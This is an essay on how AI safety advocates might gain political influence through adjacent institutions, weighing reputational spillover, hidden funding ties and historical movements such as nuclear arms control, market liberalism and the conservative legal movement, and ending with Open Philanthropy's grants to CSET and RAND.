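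In 2024, Ngo thought outsiders couldn't tell good motives from bad ones. In 2026 he thinks much of their distrust is deserved, and that the alignment community has lost any moral right to seek power on altruistic grounds. He doesn't object to people who care about alignment having power, as long as they don't gain it under false pretences and have the integrity to match it. He asks them to state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, to admit when those beliefs turn out wrong, and sometimes to walk away from money or prestige. He has also warmed to the activists who want to pause or stop AI development. He credits them with courage but doubts that they think clearly enough about politics.

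Two of Ngo's views are especially relevant to the adjacent route. He gives only modest credit to researchers who left AI companies for government, because they exchanged one kind of power for another. He also prefers individuals to speak for themselves, since group statements make it hard to hold anyone accountable. A technical standard is a group statement by design, so nobody outside the committee can tell which member insisted on a weak clause.

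He also describes how working inside an institution affected his judgement. When he reread an old forum post about the community's reluctance to challenge AI companies, he found that he had strongly downvoted it, probably because he had been afraid of alienating OpenAI. A person who joins a ministry to change it could easily acquire the same habit.

Ngo's standards are demanding, and a commenter explained why few people meet them. The commenter's research group had held back ideas that could have made AI more capable. It got no credit for this, and it struggled to keep staff and raise money. The people the community admires for their integrity usually had to join a powerful company before anyone listened to them. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, left OpenAI and then warned the public about it. Ngo replied that he mainly hopes to influence a few leaders. Older institutions use rules that work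 on people of ordinary character. A judge who owns shares in a company has to step aside from its case, and many journals require authors to disclose who funded their research.

Another reader drew the opposite lesson from Ngo's history, that the field failed because it was naive about power. On this view, better norms among researchers will achieve little unless somebody also works with governments and investors, who already have reasons to fear catastrophe. The reader argues that even a flawed regulator has more influence than a forum with excellent norms. This is a good argument for approaching insurers and finance ministries, whose interest in avoiding disaster is sincere and easy to explain. But it doesn't address Ngo's point that the last group to work with money and power on behalf of safety ended up serving them.

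### When one scandal hits everyone

Leicht's argument about backlash in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* concerns the field's structure more than motive. Leicht argues that outsiders treat safety organisations as one group because they are so tightly clustered, so one organisation's failure damages the rest.

Leicht's example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow plans for preventing catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after heavy opposition from the technology industry. Leicht calls the campaign a moonshot by some safety organisations, and says that most of the others were also hurt when it backfired. He also points out that anyone can look up which side an expert took on SB 1047, and that in a polarised environment this is enough to discredit many of them. An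 expert who backed the bill can no longer present herself to every politician as a neutral source.

When organisations share a reputation, a scandal at one can harm the others. If ten organisations each have an independent 10% chance of a scandal every year, the chance of at least one scandal is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If every scandal harms all ten, an average of 6.5 organisations are harmed each year, compared with one if scandals harm only the organisations where they start. Partial separation also reduces the average, as the middle rows show. The last column repeats the calculation for organisations that take more risks and each have a 30% chance of a scandal.

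| How outsiders see the ten | Average number hit each year (10% risk each) | Average number hit each year (30% risk each) |
|---|---|---|
| One group | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| Two groups of five | 4.1 | 8.3 |
| Five pairs | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| Ten separate organisations | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Leicht wants separation partly so that organisations can take more risks. Some could form an early alliance with unions over jobs, while others court security officials who would distrust anything that looks like left-wing opposition to technology. According to the table, ten separate organisations that take three times the risk still do better than ten cautious ones that share a reputation. The table's worst outcome is in the top right-hand corner, where organisations take more risks because they believe they are separate, but the public does not see them that way.

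The figures are invented, and they leave out the benefits of a common reputation, such as what an unknown group gains from looking like part of a respected movement. But the calculation explains why Leicht asks for visible signs of difference that require sacrifice, including open disagreement between safety groups about legislation. He would also have separate organisations do the kinds of work that many now combine. An organisation that summarises scientific opinion needs to look neutral, and it can't if it also runs a campaign.

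An established institution starts with much of the separation that Leicht wants safety groups to create. An insurer, for example, has its own customers, and its disagreements with AI safety groups arise on their own. But it can lose this advantage if most of its work on AI comes from a few experts whom a safety foundation pays. Critics have already used such links against the think tank RAND, the Horizon fellowship and the research group GovAI.

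The week before he proposed diversification, Leicht warned against what he called poisoned wins, such as quick alliances with economic incumbents worried about jobs or with environmentalists opposed to data centres. He feared that the safety movement would be blamed for every unpopular clause its allies wrote. The two essays are compatible only if a failed alliance damages just the organisations that joined it, which again requires outsiders to believe that the organisations are separate.

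### Hidden ties

Leicht rejects hiding connections as a way to look separate. He wants safety organisations to give real power to people with new ideas, and he thinks pretence rarely works and is believed even more rarely. His earlier essay makes the same point about replacing the phrase "AI safety" with "AI security". If the head of AI security asks Congress for what the head of AI safety wanted last year, someone will ask what has changed, and it won't be enough to answer that Republicans like the new word. An organisation that wants a different reputation has to give up some of its old demands.

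A reader of Leicht's essay defended concealment, arguing that a small organisation could easily present itself as highly conservative while its staff kept in touch with colleagues on the other side of politics. The reader thought this would take commitment and careful messaging, but that denials would be easy because the public is so used to conflicting claims. This may be true for a single organisation over a single year, but concealment is much less likely to succeed over longer periods.

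If a hidden tie has a 10% chance of exposure each year, the chance that it comes out within five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The people in the worked example waited three years for influence, by which time the chance of exposure was 27%. At a fidelity of 0.25 they broke even in year 9, when the chance was 61%. If a programme has ten such ties with independent risks, the chance that at least one becomes public within five years is 99.5%. The risks aren't actually independent, because a journalist who discovers one tie will look for others. The annual risk probably also rises as people pay more attention to AI.

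A connection does more damage if it is exposed later than if it is disclosed at the start. A university that announces a grant from a safety foundation may face some criticism that day. If a newspaper reveals the grant three years later, critics can question everything the university has published about AI since then, and colleagues with no connection to the money also come under suspicion.

The ethical objection to concealment applies even if no one discovers it. An economist who takes a ministry job because she worries about AI, and doesn't say so at her interview, has kept a motive to herself, as most applicants do. If a foundation secretly pays part of her salary, she has hidden an interest that her employer would have wanted to consider. If she denies it when asked, she has lied. A reasonable test is whether the host institution would have decided differently had it known. If so, concealment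 denies the host an informed decision and uses its reputation without permission. Concealment is also hard to reconcile with wanting institutions that can be trusted to govern AI.

Campaigners can be suspected of hiding their motives even when they have no secret funding. The campaign group ControlAI, which now works to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, once ran a campaign against deepfakes. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, later called that campaign misleading and guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's present strategy, denied that it was misleading and referred him to the policy report behind it. Outsiders can't settle what the campaigners privately thought, since a person can sincerely oppose deepfakes and also fear extinction. It would be dishonest to campaign against deepfakes without believing that they matter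 much, and a safety advocate who helps a union or a child-safety group faces the same temptation to feign concern for its cause.

### If the subject itself polarises people

A later review posted beneath Ngo's 2024 essay gives it a score of zero. The reviewer accepts its factual claims but thinks that Ngo and his readers badly underestimated how hard polarisation is to avoid. In the reviewer's view, Americans' party loyalty now correlates with so many of their other traits that any prominent issue will tend to divide the parties. Without electoral reform, which safety advocates cannot deliver, more attention to AI safety means more polarisation, however cooperative the advocates are.

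If the reviewer is right, a bishop or an actuary who speaks about AI will also end up on one political side, as many scientists who spoke about climate change did. The choice of institution could not prevent this, but it would affect how soon it happens and who suffers for it. The choice would still matter, because a technical standard adopted before the subject becomes partisan may survive afterwards, whereas a public campaign tends to raise the subject's profile immediately.

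Leicht's account of American politics supports part of this. Congress can pass bipartisan measures while few voters are watching, but only if they impose small burdens. When a measure imposes a large burden, one party has a reason to publicize and attack it, and many AI safety proposals are costly to the companies and politically awkward for their supporters. In 2025 he thought that Republicans associated safety policy with Democrats closely enough to punish it, while Democrats didn't care about it enough to pass it. An adjacent institution can therefore avoid attention most easily when it asks for something minor. If a standards committee proposed a test that delayed a major product by a year, the developer would find out who had written it.

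The reviewer goes too far in calling Ngo's essay irrelevant. Polarisation explains why the parties disagree about a prominent issue, but it doesn't explain why critics of AI safety focus so much on its donors and recruitment. The reviewer also admits to a US-centred view, on the grounds that the United States and China are the most likely places for superintelligence to appear first. In countries with less party division, who argues for AI safety may matter for longer.

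### The case for saying it openly

Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, rejects the search for respectable channels altogether. He argues that the field has spent a decade inventing clever alternatives to telling people plainly that AI could cause human extinction. His examples include testing organisations, the safety teams at AI companies, and think tanks that rarely mention extinction to policymakers. Each is defensible by itself, but he thinks that together they amount to avoidance, and that because of them the public and its leaders heard about the danger ten years late.

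Under ControlAI's alternative, the Direct Institutional Plan, staff send cold emails to lawmakers, explain extinction risk to those who agree to a meeting, and ask them to publicly support binding regulation. Alfour says experts had warned him that politicians weren't ready to hear this. According to his figures, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers by February 2026, and 112 had supported its campaign.

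*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, gives the newest exact count, 125 supporters by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sit at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 belong to the devolved legislatures. About three full-time staff did the work in sixteen months, and nearly half of the politicians they met who hadn't already supported the cause signed afterwards. Much of the data comes from ControlAI, and the co-authors belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded.

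They show that many politicians will listen to a frank warning, which is evidence against the experts who told Alfour otherwise. They are much weaker evidence about backlash. Lawmakers who sign ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* agree that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. A backbencher gives up little by signing, and AI companies lose nothing. A critic on LessWrong counted 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the supporters, searched for what five of them had said about AI, and found that only one had spoken about superintelligence. By May the number of MPs had grown to about 46, or 7% of the House.

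Another commenter distinguished signing a vague statement from passing a law that stops somebody from making a lot of money. ControlAI has begun trying to get such laws passed. One of its supporters, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, proposed an amendment in March 2026 that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not considered it when lgonza and the co-author wrote. Sobel has also introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. The opposition would be formidable. Official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 show at least 530 meetings on AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters, compared with about one for ControlAI. Companies that meet ministers this often may not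 yet have felt the need to attack a campaign among backbenchers.

ControlAI's results are also easier to reconcile with Ngo's view than Alfour's tone suggests. Informing elected representatives under one's own name is close to what Ngo meant by legitimacy, because it involves no hidden ties and leaves lawmakers free to refuse. The direct approach also draws on other people's credibility. The statement begins by citing Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs, and the evidence Alfour shares most often is a declaration on extinction risk signed by company leaders and academics. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, July 2026) described Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, as leading the campaign's effort.

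Alfour's better argument is about candour. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* makes a similar complaint about Washington, arguing that timid messages are useless at best, because they don't direct attention to the real problems, and may do harm. The evidence is slight. A friend who had helped to draft SB 1047 was surprised by how willing people were to endorse a book about the danger, but those who agree to do so are self-selected. The complaint still identifies a real drawback of working through outside institutions. A standards expert who believes that AI might kill everyone will spend her working day discussing documentation, because that is the committee's job. If everyone with her beliefs takes a similar job, politicians will hear a lot about documentation and little about the danger.

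She can limit this harm by stating her views in her own name outside the committee. That would make her easier to attack, but critics would have no hidden views to expose.

### When the companies ask for a slowdown

Until recently, safety groups were the obvious target for opponents of slowing AI down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the general aim, as Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). Opponents of a slowdown now have to argue with some of the people who would lose revenue from one. President Trump has done so, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading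 executives urge caution* (2026).

This gives safety advocates some cover, since critics can't easily portray the head of a leading AI company as an enemy of technology. But it could also hurt them, because a company near the front of a race has an obvious interest in asking everybody to slow down. Ngo observed in 2024 that society already regards the big AI companies as power-seeking. If voters decide that the call for a slowdown is an attempt to protect a lead, they could also become suspicious of anyone who made the same request earlier.

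Safety groups can't easily distance themselves from the AI companies. According to Ngo, safety advocates helped found three of the leading AI laboratories. Public anger is already directed at the companies' executives. After the attack on Altman's home, Transformer contrasted safety insiders, who condemned it, with members of the public who celebrated it. It also noted that the attacker was motivated by the same writing about AI doom that had inspired Altman to help found OpenAI. People this angry may not care that safety groups and AI companies disagree about most things.

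The executives' appeals were only weeks old in early October 2026, and no legislature had voted on a slowdown that would cost the companies money. Such a vote would show whether opponents blame the companies, the safety groups or both. The change already affects universities and unions that want to speak independently about AI. They used to have to show only that safety foundations weren't paying for their opinions, and now they have to show the same about AI companies.

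## What earlier movements show

AI safety has been a political issue for only a few years, too short a time to show whether influence gained through outside institutions lasts. The older movements usually cited as models are nuclear arms control, the revival of free-market economics and the American conservative legal movement, while climate change is usually cited as a warning. Historians dispute how well the models worked and what should be learned from climate change.

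### The strategists and the bomb

In the 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union were each building bombers and missiles that could quickly devastate the other. Some American scientists and strategists worried that in a crisis, either side might attack simply because it expected the other to. Their answer was "strategic stability", the idea that neither country gains by striking first if both keep their missiles in hardened silos and submarines, where an enemy can't destroy them. On this theory, missile defences are dangerous because a country that can shoot down retaliating missiles has less to fear from starting a war.

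Emanuel Adler calls these strategists an "epistemic community", a network of experts whose recognised knowledge lets them tell governments what causes a problem and which policies might solve it. They worked at universities and at RAND, which did research for the Air Force, and they sat on government advisory committees. Adler argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that because nobody had experienced a nuclear war between two armed powers, leaders' expectations depended on theories and models, which this community supplied. In 1972, more than 15 years after the strategists began, the two superpowers signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences much as the theory recommended.

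In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence* (2019), Maas applied Adler's idea to AI, arguing that organised communities of experts can spur arms control and that international norms can slow the spread of a weapon. The parallel is attractive because nobody has experience of superhuman AI either, so politicians again depend on experts' models. But the parallel explains only how experts get a hearing, and historians have since asked why governments acted on the advice.

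John D. Maurer thinks governments had several reasons for pursuing arms control. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), he distinguishes between stability, disarmament (getting rid of weapons and the organisations that produce them) and advantage (keeping the more dangerous country weaker). He argues that the Nixon administration's ABM Treaty served all these purposes. In *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), he uses newly opened archives to argue that American leaders saw the talks largely as a way to steer the arms race towards areas where the United States was ahead.

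If Maurer is right, the strategists provided a respectable argument for a deal that Nixon also wanted for other reasons. Such influence is real but fragile, because a later government may not share those reasons. The Clinton administration tried and failed to amend the treaty to allow a limited defence against small arsenals. George W. Bush then abandoned the 30-year-old treaty, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts.

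The historian of science Benjamin Wilson makes a more damaging criticism in his book *Strange Stability*. In the 2025 Harvard Gazette interview *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were*, he points out that American strategists wanted to protect their retaliatory weapons before they talked about stability. The theory therefore can't have been the source of the policy. Wilson found that the supposedly independent advisers represented powerful security institutions, including weapons contractors, and always argued for more weapons research. They also worked hard to dismiss disarmament as utopian.

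The advisers claimed that nobody could verify disarmament and that the first country to rearm would gain a large advantage. Both claims are plausible, and they could be correct even though they suited contractors. But if Wilson is right about the advisers' ties, the case is a poor model for anyone who hopes to restrain an industry from inside. It looks more like mission drift, in which the host's aims gradually replace a person's original ones. Wilson thinks some of the scientists unknowingly served forces they claimed to oppose, much as Ngo thinks safety researchers did at AI companies.

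### What the test-ban scientists gave up

Other scientists took their case to the public. The British physicist Joseph Rotblat began studying the radioactive effects of nuclear tests in 1954 and calculated that the United States was greatly understating them. Press coverage of his findings increased public outrage. In 1957, the chemist Linus Pauling started an appeal for a complete ban on testing, and 2,000 American scientists signed it within two weeks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned all tests except those underground.

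The exception for underground tests came from a technical dispute. Since 1946, the United States had insisted that arms control agreements were worthless without adequate means of control. In 1959, American and Soviet negotiators could not agree on how to detect small underground explosions, so they eventually settled for a treaty that left them out, as Barth explains. The treaty gave campaigners against fallout most of what they wanted, although France and China did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively. Campaigners who wanted to stop the development of new weapons got very little, since the laboratories could continue testing underground.

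The historian Paul Rubinson argues that scientists could influence government policy only if they accepted nuclear deterrence, even though moral concern had drawn many of them to the issue. His *Redefining Science* describes a government that treated science as a strictly technical activity in the service of national security and dismissed moral objections to nuclear weapons as "emotional". Scientists who refused to go along could lose their advisory roles. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, recommended against developing the much more powerful hydrogen bomb, and his career as an adviser ended in 1954 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024).

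Sticking to technical arguments did not protect the scientists for long, and their credibility helped much less once opponents could also call on scientists. Rubinson's dissertation, *Containing science*, describes how the government responded to technical objections to nuclear weapons by promoting equally technical objections to disarmament. During the congressional debate on the 1963 treaty, Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, opposed the ban, and other well-credentialed physicists questioned whether it was workable or useful. The public saw experts disagree, which weakened both the case for the treaty and the scientists' reputation for objectivity.

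Rubinson and Adler study overlapping people in the same decades but reach different conclusions because they ask different questions. Rubinson asks whether the scientists achieved disarmament, which they didn't, and concludes that the government consistently defeated their dissent. Adler describes an expert community that changed how the superpowers thought, having asked whether the ideas of arms control became normal practice, which they did. If governments adopt careful testing rules while companies go on building AI systems that some researchers consider too dangerous to build at all, historians could similarly disagree about whether AI safety had succeeded.

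According to a review of *Redefining Science*, the scientists who had objected on moral grounds lost favour with policymakers but became relevant again in the 1980s, when a grassroots movement against nuclear weapons grew. They had kept their original message, which eventually appealed to a different audience.

### Hayek's long game

In *The Intellectuals and Socialism* (1949), the economist Friedrich Hayek described a strategy for changing public opinion. He claimed that socialism had begun with theorists rather than workers and spread through "second-hand dealers in ideas", such as journalists, teachers, ministers of religion and novelists, who pass on ideas they did not invent. Hayek thought defenders of free markets had neglected these people and been too timid to offer them a rival utopia.

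Hayek had already started to build a network in 1947, when he gathered sympathetic scholars at Mont Pèlerin in Switzerland, where they founded a society that still meets. Antony Fisher, a former wartime pilot, had read Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* and was thinking of entering politics. Hayek advised him to set up a research institute instead. Fisher made a fortune from chicken farming and in 1955 founded the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA) in London, which published readable pamphlets on market economics for students, journalists and politicians. Margaret Thatcher, who knew the institute's work well, became prime minister in 1979, 24 years after Fisher founded the IEA and more than 30 years after the Mont Pèlerin meeting.

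The movement stated its ideas openly but was sometimes guarded about its purpose. Hayek published his strategy in a law review. But Oliver Smedley, who helped Fisher found the IEA, wrote to him that its literature should give no sign of political bias, because opponents might otherwise question whether it was really a charity. Richard Cockett printed the letter in his history of the think tanks, *Thinking the Unthinkable* (1994). By then Thatcher had won three elections and left office, so the embarrassing disclosure came too late to stop the movement's programme.

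The think tanks' own effect is harder to judge. In *Masters of the Universe* (2012), the historian Daniel Stedman Jones gives a large role to the crisis of the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment rose together and discredited existing policies. The IEA had an alternative ready, but it did not cause the inflation. Milton Friedman, the movement's best-known economist, described his job as keeping ideas available until a crisis made politicians want them. An AI disaster might create similar demand for safety proposals, which would favour having a well-drafted plan ready in a credible institution. However, nobody could know when the plan would be needed, and the disaster might be too large to recover from.

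The movement's message also changed as it spread. Angus Burgin shows in *The Great Persuasion* (2012) that many early members of Hayek's society had serious doubts about unrestrained markets. Friedman expressed few of these doubts in the later version that reached the public. The movement's own success seems to have made its message more extreme, whereas discussions of fidelity usually assume that institutions weaken a message.

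In a 2016 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What the EA community can learn from the rise of the neoliberals*, Kerry Vaughan used this history to recommend patient investment in ideas and the people who spread them. The advice is reasonable for a movement that can wait decades. It is harder to apply to AI safety because the market liberals had natural allies in business. A company that pays less tax when a think tank succeeds has a good reason to donate to it. AI safety rules mostly impose costs on the companies they regulate, so advocates would have to look for money elsewhere, for example from insurers that would have to pay for accidents.

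### The conservative lawyers' false start

The American conservative legal movement is the most useful of these cases because its best-known historian, the political scientist Steven Teles, recorded its failures. *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008) describes how conservatives in the 1970s tried to counter liberal victories in the courts. They first copied their opponents' public-interest law firms, founding the Pacific Legal Foundation in 1973 and then several regional firms. Most had little effect because they depended on business donors and spent much of their time reacting to other people's cases.

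Around 1980, the lawyer Michael Horowitz bluntly argued in a report for the Scaife Foundation, a conservative donor, that the firms were too close to business and had neglected ideas and law schools, where future judges were learning which arguments counted as respectable.

Other conservatives were already working there. Henry Manne, a law professor, ran economics courses for law professors from 1971 and for federal judges from 1976. For many years, the John M. Olin Foundation funded programmes at leading law schools in law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to assess legal rules. In 1982, students at Yale and Chicago founded the Federalist Society. It organised debates, often with liberal opponents, but brought no lawsuits and took no official position on cases. Republican administrations found many of their lawyers and judges among the people who attended the debates.

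The results came slowly. In 1995, the Supreme Court struck down a federal law for exceeding Congress's power over interstate commerce, the first time it had done so in almost 60 years. In 2022, justices with ties to the Federalist Society overturned the constitutional right to abortion. Presidents and senators put those justices on the Court, so the Society was not solely responsible for the outcome. But a president who wants conservative judges needs to know who they are, and by 2022 the Society had been bringing them together for 40 years.

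Teles rejects what he calls the "myth of diabolical competence", the belief among liberals that conservatives had followed a master plan. In his account, conservatives tried things, failed, and had donors patient enough to pay for another attempt. Those donors could also tell when something had failed. AI safety funders have the money to be patient, but they may not have ten years to find out that their first set of institutions was wrong.

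The Federalist Society was open about its conservative and libertarian views. The Olin Foundation was more discreet, although its name and politics were hardly secret. James Piereson, who ran it, later explained that a law school dean would have refused money for conservative constitutional law, but would see law and economics as a programme with academic content. His account implies that some law schools would have decided differently if the foundation had been completely frank.

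Law and economics did not remain a conservative project, partly because it was real scholarship. Liberals had been among its founders, and more took it up as the subject became normal. The universities gave the field a standing the donor could not have bought, but the donor lost control of its conclusions. Anyone who endows a chair in AI safety should expect a similar trade-off.

The Society, a debating club that had avoided official positions for decades, became important enough to have enemies in both parties. Democrats came to treat membership as evidence against a judicial nominee. In May 2025, after a court ruled against his tariffs, President Trump publicly attacked the Society for the advice it had given him on judges in his first term.

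### How climate change became a party issue

In June 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had begun. George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president that year, promised to act on it. In 1992, he signed the United Nations climate convention, which required no binding cuts in emissions, and the Senate approved it with little opposition. In 1997, after negotiators had begun to discuss binding cuts, the Senate voted 95–0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. Senators from both parties resisted expensive action at that time, and only later did the resistance come mainly from Republicans.

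In 2009, the House of Representatives passed a bill to cap emissions with only eight Republican votes, and the bill never passed the Senate. The large climate law of 2022 passed with no Republican votes, and in 2025 a Republican Congress repealed much of it. The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap found in Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010 that liberal and conservative members of the public also moved further apart on global warming.

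*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an essay from July 2026, uses this history as a warning. It describes a hypothetical astronomer who discovers an asteroid that has a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035, then spends her spare time posting about zoning reform. People would start to wonder how seriously she took the asteroid. The essay argues that AI safety advocates who comment on housing or the Middle East damage their cause in the same way.

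The essay gives several explanations for what went wrong on climate: fossil-fuel companies deliberately presented it as a left-wing cause, the solutions resembled what the left already wanted, and activists weighed in on many unrelated subjects. It cites no sources for these explanations, and some are better supported than others.

*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), a history of the organised opposition by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes a small group of eminent physicists, several of them veterans of Cold War weapons programmes, who founded the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984. The institute first defended President Reagan's plan for missile defence and later cast doubt on climate science. Peter Jacques, Dunlap and Mark Freeman examined 141 English-language books sceptical of environmental problems, published between 1972 and 2005, and found that over 92% had links to conservative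 think tanks. The kind of institution that Fisher built to spread market economics was also effective at resisting environmental rules. Opponents of AI regulation can use universities, think tanks and retired experts as easily as safety advocates can.

The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found in *Party Cues in the News* (2021) that Republican voters became more sceptical about climate change partly in reaction to Democratic politicians who spoke about it. If so, industry did not have to persuade Republicans that climate was a Democratic issue, because they were already seeing Democrats talk about it on the evening news.

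The activists' other causes probably explain less of the partisan division. Only eight House Republicans supported the emissions bill in 2009, ten years before the Green New Deal, the best-known attempt to combine climate policy with jobs and health care. Such packages may have made the division harder to repair, but they can't have started it. An AI safety movement that keeps to its own issue might therefore still become partisan once its proposals threaten to cost somebody a lot of money.

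The essay accepts that AI safety is itself political and doesn't claim that silence on other subjects is enough. It recommends that safety organisations endorse nobody except perhaps over AI, that people in public roles keep their other causes private, and that the movement cultivate supporters in both parties. One commenter objected that avoiding the left had already done harm, because people who might have fought the AI companies from outside lacked the left's suspicion of commercial motives and joined those companies instead. The essay's author replied that Republicans would hold power until at least 2028 and that several of them, including Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, were seriously worried about AI. Another commenter doubted that the American pattern is universal, citing polling in which almost half the prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing party, supported action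 on climate change.

This advice is awkward for anyone who works through adjacent institutions, because all of them have other causes. A union that campaigns on AI also campaigns on wages, and a church that speaks about AI may also speak about abortion. Even if a safety group follows the essay's rules in its own statements, voters may judge it by what its partner says. The risk is smaller with an insurer or a standards committee, whose other work is rarely controversial.

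### Time, openness and what the host kept

The table compares how long these movements took, how open they were, and what became of their message. The starting dates are debatable, since every movement has predecessors, and the table lists only each movement's first clear results.

| Movement | Start and first clear result | Openness about aims | What became of the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear stability | Mid-1950s to 1972 | Open about the theory, less so about ties to contractors | Made room for more weapons research |
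| Test ban | 1954 to 1963 | Open | Shrank from a full ban to all but underground tests |
| Market liberals | 1947 to 1979 | Hayek open, the IEA guarded | Became more extreme |
| Conservative lawyers | 1973 to 1995 | Federalist Society open, Olin Foundation discreet | Survived in the Society, broadened in the universities |
| Climate | 1988 to 2022 | Open | Became a Democratic cause |

These delays are far longer than the three years in the worked example. At the example's fidelity of 0.25, the indirect route breaks even after three times the delay, so a 22-year wait like the conservative lawyers' would postpone break-even to year 66. This comparison somewhat undervalues the lawyers' result, since control of the Supreme Court is worth much more than two people moving 30 units a year, but even a result that large doesn't help if it comes after the deadline. Metaculus forecasters expected the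 first general AI system in 2032, six years from now. Only the test-ban campaign achieved its result that quickly, and only if counted from Pauling's appeal. That campaign was also the most public, and it concerned a harm that people could already measure.

Openness doesn't clearly predict success. Neither the IEA nor the Olin Foundation was fully frank, but both got much of what they wanted. Their success counts against the claim that concealment always fails, though not against the ethical objection to it. They also had advantages that AI safety groups lack. Few people were investigating the IEA in 1955, whereas journalists and political opponents already track who funds AI safety.

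The institutions that gave a message the most authority were often the ones that changed it most. Government advisers on nuclear weapons had direct access to presidents and had to accept deterrence to keep it. The Federalist Society kept its views because its founders created and controlled it, but it had to wait for its members to reach influential positions. An AI safety advocate who wants to be heard soon will probably have to join a powerful institution and compromise more on their message.

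### The movements nobody wrote about

Historians rarely write about failed movements, so famous cases like these can mislead readers about the odds of success. Suppose 100 movements try to work through established institutions and five succeed. If historians write about every success and one failure in 20, they will produce about ten histories, and half will describe a success. A reader who judges by those histories will think the strategy works half the time, when it works 5% of the time.

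The same problem affects lessons about method. Patient donors supported both the market liberals and the conservative lawyers, so patience looks like a cause of success. Whether the evidence supports this depends on how many failed movements also had patient donors. No one has collected those figures, but invented ones can show why they matter. If 5% of all movements succeed, and 80% of successes and 40% of failures had patient donors, a movement with such donors would have a 9.5% chance of succeeding. If 80% of failures had them too, the chance would still be 5%.

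Comparisons within a single movement are more reliable. Teles could compare the conservative law firms of the 1970s with later efforts that had the same general aims and faced the same courts. His conclusion that dependence on business hurt the early firms therefore has better support than any lesson drawn from the movement's overall success, although his evidence still comes from one movement in one country.

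Arms control offers a similar check. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers* studies the cooperative programmes that the United States and Russia set up in the 1990s on nuclear non-proliferation and arms control. They had the support of a network of scientists and strategists like the one Adler described. Many looked promising and then faltered. The usual explanation is high-level politics and changing national interests. If that explanation is right, Adler's strategists succeeded partly because both governments wanted an agreement, and a similar network could do much less once the governments wanted other things.

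## Case reports: security think tanks and fellows placed in government

AI safety has its own, shorter record in security policy. In January 2019, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a five-year, $55 million grant to Georgetown University to launch a think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Open Philanthropy later funded technology policy work at RAND, where some of the nuclear strategists had worked, and fellowships that placed technical specialists in Congress and federal agencies.

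### What the money built

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains the grant. The funder thought that national security officials often confused technological superiority with security. A lead over rivals does nothing to prevent accidents, and a single-minded race for one could make them more likely. Good advice might persuade officials to take those dangers seriously. One of Open Philanthropy's doubts was that CSET might do harm by drawing regulators' attention to AI too early. That concern is nearly the opposite of what critics later accused the funder of wanting.

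Open Philanthropy made the grant in large part because of CSET's director, Jason Matheny. He had run IARPA, the research organisation of the American intelligence agencies, and people in defence and intelligence vouched for him. Open Philanthropy also thought he was unusually alert to the risks of new technology and shared its interest in doing as much good as possible. His founding team included former intelligence and homeland security officials, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy. CSET was new, but it carried an old university's name and people in Washington already trusted its staff. Almost all its money came from Open Philanthropy.

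In 2019, Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left. He joined the Biden White House in March 2021, and five months later Open Philanthropy recommended its second-largest grant to CSET. Matheny later became president of RAND, where Open Philanthropy made several gifts for him to spend at his discretion. The table gives the amounts listed on the grant pages of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

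| Date | Recipient | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55 million over five years | Launch |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8 million | General support |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38.92 million over three years | General support |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Policy training and a research fund |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | The same, plus RAND's graduate school and a China research centre |
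| April 2024 | RAND | $2.5 million | Policy training and a research fund |
| After July 2024 | RAND | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | RAND | $2.5 million | The same uses as in October 2023 |

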